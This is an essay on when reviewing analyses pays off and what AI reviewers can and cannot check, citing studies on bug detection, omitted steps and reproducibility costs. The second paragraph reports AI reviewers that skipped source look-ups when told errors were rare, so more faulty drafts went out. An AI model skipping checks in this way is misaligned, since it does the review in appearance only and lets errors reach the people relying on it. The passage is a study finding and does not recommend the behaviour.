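A review makes sense only if it costs less than doing the work again. If R is the time to review an analysis, D the time to redo it and q the share of analyses that the reviewer rejects and has to redo, reviewing saves time when

R + qD < D, or R < (1 − q)D

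If an analysis takes four hours to redo and reviewers reject a quarter of the analyses they check, review saves time only if it takes less than three hours per analysis. This calculation leaves out the harm from errors the reviewer misses, which can matter much more than the time spent on review.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured that cost with AI reviewers that could look up the source of the figures in a draft. In fact, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the instructions gave the true rate, all 40 reviews looked something up. When the instructions put it at 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft, but 22.5% more of the drafts went out with an error. At the assumed 600 minutes to deal with each error, that cost

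0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes per draft

Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which the reviewer never looked at such a line.

Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce one published economics study. AI agents lower that cost by saving time. In Nadgir and colleagues' experiment, working without an agent took about twice as long. Five of the 25 manual sessions ran out of time after three hours, and none of the sessions with an agent did. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports a four- to sixfold time saving, even counting the time spent reviewing and fixing the AI's code, but the comparison relies on the researchers' own recollections of similar work.

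Long programs can cancel the saving in reviewer effort. A model can write 2,000 lines in minutes, and a person may need days to read them properly. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that generated material faster than they could evaluate it together. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that an author organises an argument once, while every later reader has to check it. The same applies to a program that is ten times longer than it needs to be. Comparing such a program's output with a second program's usually takes less work than reading every line.

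### Whether code exposes assumptions or buries them

People who want AI systems to provide their code argue that the code exposes assumptions a summary would leave out, as it did with the shop's undelivered parcels. A better-informed reader can also examine the code later, as Herndon did with the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet.

The opposing view is that code hides assumptions where only experts look. Fewer than one in five of O'Brien's respondents mentioned reading the code. Some scientists in Hugie's study weren't at all comfortable with programming. Even a fluent programmer may not realise that a line contains a choice, because nothing marks it as one.

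In an experiment reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. It caught three of the bugs every time and a fourth 80% of the time. It never caught the fifth, in a function that estimates an interest rate between two known rates. The function used a straight line, but bond markets by convention use log-linear interpolation. Halfway between 2% and 4%, a straight line gives 3%, while log-linear interpolation gives √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.83%. Both formulas look ordinary and run without error. Five functions are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss such bugs, but the case shows that even a capable code reader can miss one for lack of subject knowledge.

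The two views are probably right about different readers. Someone who knows both the subject and the programming language gains a great deal from the code. A subject expert who can't program gains much less, but if the program prints its intermediate tables and row counts, the expert can question a result without reading the line that produced it, as with the two-row table of returns. A reader who knows neither the subject nor the language benefits mainly from being able to pass the code to someone else or to an AI reviewer.

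### What AI reviewers can take over

AI reviewers are best at comparing code with the data and with the written report. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 data analyses by graduate students, then compared the results with reviews by other students that the course instructor had checked. The agents raised only 32% to 36% of the problems that people had raised, but they reported many that people had not.

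Many of those extra findings were silent errors. Some programs tested a model on simulated data instead of the real data. Others loaded a series in reverse order, or assumed 365 trading days a year for stock prices when markets trade on about 252. The agents also found reported numbers that did not match the code's output. The researchers did not check every finding, so some may be false alarms.

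Human reviewers raised 271 problems that all four agents missed. Of these, 79 concerned the argument, 77 the interpretation of the statistics, 60 the figures and presentation, 40 how to improve the model and 15 knowledge of the subject. For instance, people questioned how a dataset defined a "free and fair" election. Giving the agents a checklist or more stages of review changed which technical problems they found, but didn't clearly bring their reviews closer to the human ones.

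In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. One scientist thought the human reviewers of a paper were very good and that the AI "only exceeded them in checking the code".

AI reviewers have quickly become better at finding ordinary bugs. Yang and colleagues gave them 1,000 changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a version released about five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that had got past the original reviewers. AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large changes, and comments in the code misled some of them. They mostly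 read the code and seldom ran it, though they could.

Other errors are omissions, so there is no faulty passage for a reviewer to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In Park and colleagues' experiment, human readers also had trouble noticing missing steps. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a reviewer who pools comments from several systems has to sort through the false alarms from each.

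Running the code gives reviewers better-supported findings, but someone still has to check them. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that tests a paper's claims by running its experiments. The average cost was $14.40 per paper where an experiment finished. People who examined the system's findings on points that human reviewers hadn't raised accepted 84.6% of them.

A weaker model is a less reliable reviewer because it misses faults and also misjudges correct code. In *From Discussion to Execution* (2026), Qwen 3 scored 0.78 when judging faulty data-science code and 0.50 on the corrected versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A weaker model's objection to a program may therefore be weak evidence of a fault. Its approval is weak evidence too, since even a strong checker approved 87% of the wrong answers in Sourati and colleagues' test.

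Judging whether an analysis is defensible is harder to delegate than checking whether its code is correct. Miao and colleagues found that an AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28 of 40 analyses. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a second person's opinion may not settle the matter either.

An AI reviewer can therefore make the first check of the code, the data handling and whether the numbers match the output. A person should judge what the result means and whether the analysis answers the question. If AI comments do pull attention towards minor problems, it makes sense for the person to start before reading them. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to work on the problem before seeing the advice, although this took more effort. The shop owner could write down what net revenue should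 include, and roughly how large it should be, before reading the AI reviewer's comments.
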